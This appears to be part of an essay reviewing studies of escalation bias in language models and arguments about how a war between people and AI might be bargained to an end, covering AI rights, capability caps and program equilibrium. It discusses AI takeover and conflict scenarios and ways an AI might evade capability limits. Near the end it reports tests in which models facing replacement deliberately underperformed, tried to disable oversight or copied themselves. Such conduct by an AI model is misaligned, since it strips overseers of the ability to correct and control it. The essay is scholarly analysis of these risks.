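| In charge, with a second model advising | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Deciding jointly with an equal | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| As an executive tied to the failing division | Gave it 68.95% on average |

When o4-mini decided alone, it cut its losses, and it was slightly more willing to do so when it had made the first choice itself. Staw found the opposite effect in people.

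In a further experiment, o4-mini advised a human executive and never supported putting more money into a failing division. But when a division had done well, the model supported moving money out of it in 86% of cases and reinvesting in only 6%. The second result makes no obvious sense, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Either the model gave poor advice or the measure did not capture what the researchers intended.

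The result for equals is the most striking but also one of the least certain. Barkett and colleagues do not say what counted as escalation in those trials. They report that the two groups gave averages of 46.2% and 99.2% of the money to one of the divisions, which would put the overall average near 73%, but they give it as 48.7%. Two models talking to each other may well reinforce a bad decision, but the true rate of escalation could be far from 99%.

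In the last experiment, o4-mini played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than 20 years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and owned stock options tied to that division. Such a person might put money into the division to raise the value of the options, even without caring about past investments. The researchers compared the result only with an even split, not with a group that lacked these pressures. The result is therefore better evidence of self-interest than of sunk costs, and the executive resembles a leader who fights on to stay in office.

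Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested sunk costs more directly by asking gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, whether to continue a project. Some descriptions of the project mentioned money already spent and others did not. Mentioning it raises the share of people who continue by about 35 percentage points, but it changed the model's rate of continuing by at most 1.9 points, and usually not at all. Naming the experiment, using invented projects, or telling the model to be agreeable or sceptical made no difference.

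The right answer was easy because the descriptions included explicit statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A general's report on a failing offensive is seldom so clear, and past losses could have more influence when the prospects are debatable.

When o4-mini decided alone, it also cut its losses, so the two studies agree on the simplest case. Their results differ only where Barkett and colleagues added a second model or a personal stake, neither of which was in Bose's sunk-cost test. A model can therefore ignore money already spent and still back a failing project because its role rewards it for doing so.

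Bose's other experiments suggest that such results should be read with caution. In one task, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer to an easy question. The same model never followed them when the task looked routine, but did so 83.3% of the time when the instructions named the famous conformity experiment it came from. Some models may produce the behaviour that a test is known for. In a simulated nuclear crisis, that behaviour could be the escalation described in decades of books on nuclear strategy.

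Neither study of failing choices involved war. Nobody died in the scenarios, no enemy could respond, and stopping didn't require anyone's agreement. Even a model with no sunk-cost bias could fight for too long if it kept overestimating how likely the enemy was to give in soon, as bidders do in the dollar auction. If past deaths deserve some moral weight, as Lazar argues, a model that ignored them completely would be making a different mistake.

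A more useful test would describe a war to a model, with a fixed forecast and a settlement on offer, and change one detail at a time. If the model were more willing to fight on after 10,000 deaths than after 100, with the same prospects, it would be counting past losses as a reason to continue. If it fought on only when playing the person who had ordered the war, the cause would more likely be self-justification, provided that person stood to lose nothing by settling. Researchers would have to ask each question many times and should not tell the model what they were testing.

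## Whether a war between people and an AI could be ended

The AI models in those tests made decisions for a government or a company. An AI might also fight people for aims of its own. This has never happened, so arguments about it rest on formal models and on what researchers know about wars between people.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks how likely such a war is. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what an opponent will do, and have roughly human-level power. The AI side could be one agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a company or government of different AIs. It might also be a rebel movement, since states may well treat AI systems as slaves, giving them a strong reason to start a civil war.

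Goldstein accepts the bargaining model, in which some deal is better for both sides than fighting. He argues that people and AIs would be unusually likely to fail to reach one, because the two sides would disagree about who would win and lack obvious places to stop, and because AIs would keep getting stronger. He writes about how a war would start and escalate. His argument also has implications for ending one, but he does not draw them.

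A war can end by agreement only if each side has someone who can order it to stop fighting. A single AI could give that order, and identical copies might all judge an offer the same way, but a loose collection of different AIs might have no leader who could commit the rest to a deal. Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs to make it hard for them to act together. This might prevent a war, but if one broke out anyway, there might be no one who could agree to peace on behalf of all the AIs.

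### Learning who is stronger

Goldstein gives several reasons why the winner would be hard to predict. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, may not harm a machine. Training also produces strategies that no engineer wrote, so people cannot easily tell what an AI would do in new conditions.

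Uncertainty about who would win would not by itself prevent a deal if both sides estimated the same odds of victory for each. But people and an AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side may bluff. Some people may also be certain of victory because they refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent at all.

Fighting would correct some of these mistakes, though Goldstein does not discuss this. The first battles would provide the missing track record, and people who thought an AI could not fight back would soon learn that it could. Weisiger found that leaders who hope for an easy victory usually learn quickly that they won't get one, which suggests that a war based only on such hopes might be short.

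But battles are informative only if the enemy stays much the same from one to the next. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that they have a 30% chance of winning any battle against a strong AI and a 60% chance against a weak one. If they win the first three battles, they should lower the probability that the AI is strong from 50% to 11%. Now suppose that after each battle a weak AI has a 20% chance of becoming strong. After the same three victories, people should think there is a 43% chance that the AI they face in the fourth battle is strong, which is only slightly below the 50% they started with.

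The two sides might also disagree about what counts as a victory. If people destroy a data centre, they may become more confident of winning, while an AI with copies elsewhere sees little reason to lower its estimate of its own chances. The attack would then make a deal harder to reach.

Goldstein's remedies are better tests of military ability, wargames, more research into how AI systems reason, and AIs that analyse data much as people do. Most of this would have to happen in peacetime, because an AI at war would have little reason to let people examine it unless it expected the results to frighten them into offering better terms.

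### Making a truce safe while AI improves

People can expect AI to gain power during any truce. Goldstein points out that models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, that some abilities appear suddenly, and that AIs may speed up AI development. People might therefore attack before the AI grows stronger, and an AI that expected this might attack first. The same commitment problem arises with any enemy that can rearm during a truce, but nobody knows how fast an AI could do so.

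How quickly a truce would shift power matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a province that yields 1 a year, let side A be people and side B an AI. People have a 0.7 chance of winning, and fighting now is worth 6 to them. Suppose a truce would lower their chance to 0.3. If it falls that far in one year, the best peace the AI can credibly offer is worth 4.6 to people, so they fight on. If it falls by 0.1 a year for four years, peace can be worth up to 6.06 to them, slightly more than fighting. Goldstein cites a similar result from Fearon, that rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power.

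His remedy is to cap improvements in AI capabilities. A cap agreed as part of a truce could still allow slow improvement. Checking it would be difficult. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but they could easily miss an AI that had found a better way to use its existing chips.

Goldstein also sees a problem with bargaining over such limits, because the limits themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and must then trust the people who control it. He compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its holder a military advantage. He sees no obvious compromise on an AI's right to improve itself, since even a limited right allows a limited shift in power. The example suggests that this is too pessimistic, because both sides can accept a shift that is small or slow enough.

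### Finding a place to stop

Two enemies who both want to limit a war still have to agree on the limit, often without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. A coastline is one, and so is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein uses this game to show why they matter:

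| | Enemy fights a total war | Enemy fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight a total war** | You 0.1, enemy 0.1 | You 0.3, enemy 0 |
| **You fight a limited war** | You 0, enemy 0.3 | You 0.4, enemy 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Goldstein argues that most of the usual focal points would be missing. An AI may have no civilians, in which case people could not offer to spare them in return for their own. It may hold no territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Even tit for tat, the rule of treating others as they have treated you, requires each side to have something comparable to what the other has lost.

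The same gap would make a ceasefire hard to draw up, though Goldstein does not draw this conclusion. Negotiators in Korea could mark the front on a map and clear a zone on either side of it. A ceasefire with an AI that operates over the internet might instead have to list data centres, power stations and networks that each side must leave alone. The sides would then argue about who had broken the ceasefire, because a cyberattack can come from a stray copy of the AI or from a human criminal.

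Goldstein proposes that people create the missing symmetry by giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, or by keeping civilian and military AIs clearly apart. He also draws on the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that enemies publish "price lists" for attacks. A list might match each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AIs attacked that city.

A territory would be the most useful of these for ending a war, since it would give the AI somewhere to withdraw to and both sides a border to watch. It would also give the AI a base, so people would probably want limits on what it could build there. The price list is less convincing, because people can't restore a city the way an AI may be able to restore a lost cluster from a backup.

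### Rights that give both sides more to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing what each side would gain from peace. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has a strong reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its own goals once it has been replaced. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. The table gives their illustrative payoffs before and after this change.

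| What happens | Without these rights | With these rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| One attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without the rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A right not to be switched off is also a weak solution, because people would lose whatever the AI gained and would be tempted to repeal it.

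Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In the model, each side gains 3 units from each trade, so after 1,667 trades it has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking.

This total counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only up to a point, because even an endless series of discounted trades has a finite value. At 3 per trade, the series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount from each trade to the next is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of up to about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% with one a week. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the gains could be large enough. But a side that thought the other might attack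 soon would have reason to discount them heavily.

Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome under these rights, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If peace is worth 6,000, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to keep it too. If peace is worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. For example, Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded.

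The model does not directly show how to stop a war, because an attack in it ends the game and the loser never recovers. If a real war reached a stalemate, the prospect of trade would be a reason to settle, and small exchanges would let each side test the other at little risk. But people would be offering rights to an enemy that had just attacked them, and the AI would have to believe that people would not withdraw those rights after it disarmed. The offer would be most credible if people were earning a lot from the trade.

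Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that people have, including a right to improve themselves, a right to copy themselves without oversight, and comprehensive privacy rights, which would make an AI's strength harder to judge. These restrictions would also suit a peace treaty. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking them. Salib and Goldstein want the penalty for a violation to depend on how much it helps an AI become too powerful to control, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

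They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm an AI far more than it harmed people. After a war, such a system could do part of a guarantor's job by making renewed fighting more damaging. An outside guarantor might be hard to find if all of humanity had been on one side, because the remaining candidates would be AIs that had stayed out of the war. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes that AIs should own the computing power they run on, argues that AIs would value a legal order partly because it would protect them from one another.

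### Programs that can read each other

An AI may also be able to make promises that people cannot. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how two computer programs could cooperate even in a game like the one without rights, where each player does better by attacking. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack.*

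The texts match, so both programs keep the peace and each player gets 3,000. If one player submits anything else, such as a program that always attacks, the texts no longer match, so the other program attacks and the player who switched gets at most 1,000. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so peace is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court can enforce an agreement.

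The method also works for unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that suitable programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. Many outcomes can meet that condition, so the players still have to agree on one. The programs' texts must also match exactly, so one extra space would start a war. Programs can simulate each other instead of comparing texts, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs cannot support all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

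People could not rely on this method directly, because nobody can read a president's brain the way they can read a computer file, and a government's decision depends on many people, including future leaders. A government could hand a decision to a machine whose code the enemy could inspect, but it would have to convince the enemy that nobody would override the machine.

An AI might also be less readable than the theory requires. A language model is billions of numbers, and having a complete copy of them is not enough to know what the model will do in a war. People would also need to know that the copy they had inspected was the one in control and that no others were hidden.

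DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops several of Tennenholtz's assumptions. In its model, two AIs can commit in stages, at different times, and can choose what to learn about each other before committing. One might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half. It could also leave part of the decision to a successor it has trained, or add a procedure for renegotiating under certain conditions.

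Such commitments can prevent a conflict by making a promise believable, but they can also cause one. If one AI has committed to demanding 50% of a resource and the other to demanding 70%, both must carry out whatever they said they would do if bargaining failed, which may mean fighting. An AI may refuse to look at the other's commitments so that the other gains nothing by committing first. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information.

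The model does not cover people, but it suggests what they might face. Suppose people and an AI are fighting over resources worth 100, and each side expects to get 40 from fighting on. If the AI proves that it will never accept less than 59, people should accept the remaining 41, because they expect only 40 from fighting. But if they have already committed to taking no less than 50, the demands total 109, which is more than the 100 available, and the war continues. An AI's ability to keep its word would therefore help end a war only if the AI used it to promise restraint, or left itself a way to renegotiate.

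### An AI with no need for a deal

All this assumes that the AI has something to fear or gain from people. Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humanity, because models of strategic conflict do not apply when one side is so much stronger, as when people step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work.

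Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had nothing to gain from trading with people. Even if it were better than people at everything, it could gain by leaving them the work it valued least. Suppose an AI can produce either 1,000 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, and a person can do one repair an hour. The AI gives up 100 units of research for each repair it does itself, so it should be willing to trade a person up to that much for a repair. But Salib and Goldstein concede that the gain disappears if people use up something the AI needs more than their work, such as energy. If the energy that supports a person for an hour could produce 150 units of research, the AI would do better without the person.

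The bargaining model leads to a similar conclusion. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning and would use up resources worth 0.5% of the prize to finish the war, it will leave people no more than 1.5%. That might still be enough for them to survive on, so a deal is possible in principle. But if guarding against the survivors would take more resources than the AI saved by making peace, it would finish the war.

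The objection therefore matters most for timing. An AI that has reason to bargain today may have none after a few years of growth, so people would need to settle while they could still seriously damage it, on terms that preserved that ability.

### Whether an AI could be in the right

Few philosophers have written about whether an AI could have a just cause for war. Erica Neely comes close in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). She thinks it would be unethical to impose the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, on a true AI, because it would deny the AI a right to self-defence. Her point concerns an AI under attack, and a right to self-defence does not by itself include a right to wage war.

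Any such right depends on whether an AI can be wronged at all. Many philosophers think the answer depends on sentience, the capacity to feel. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even an AI without feelings could in principle be a person in the political sense used by the philosopher John Rawls, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. That could give the AI a claim to fair treatment, but it would not settle when the AI may use force to protect that claim.

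*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the worry that giving AIs rights would outlaw switching off a dangerous one. It argues that human rights conflict all the time and are balanced through due process, and that conflicts between people and AIs could be settled the same way. An AI that could contest its shutdown before a fair court would have a weaker case for using force to prevent it.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI could come to see people as a threat to its existence, and that efforts to control it might cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. This is a reason to expect an AI to fight, but it doesn't show that the AI would be justified in fighting.

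Developers' published principles address the narrower question of what a model should do when it thinks its task is wrong. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector and to voice disagreement through legitimate channels, but rules out deception, sabotage, escape, and resistance to shutdown or retraining. The aim of a refusal should also be to avoid taking part, not to steer the outcome. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to adopt self-preservation or the enforcement of morality as goals of their own.

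Under Anthropic's principles, a model that thinks an offensive is unjust may refuse to plan it, but may not pretend to help while secretly spoiling the plan. It also may not defend itself against its developer, a restriction close to the one Neely objects to. Anthropic's reason is that people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust, so they could not tell if an AI that was sure of its cause was mistaken.

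The principles describe how developers want an AI to behave, but training does not guarantee that it will. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models that expected to be replaced made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. People negotiating with an AI would therefore need better evidence of its intentions than the principles its developer wrote for it.
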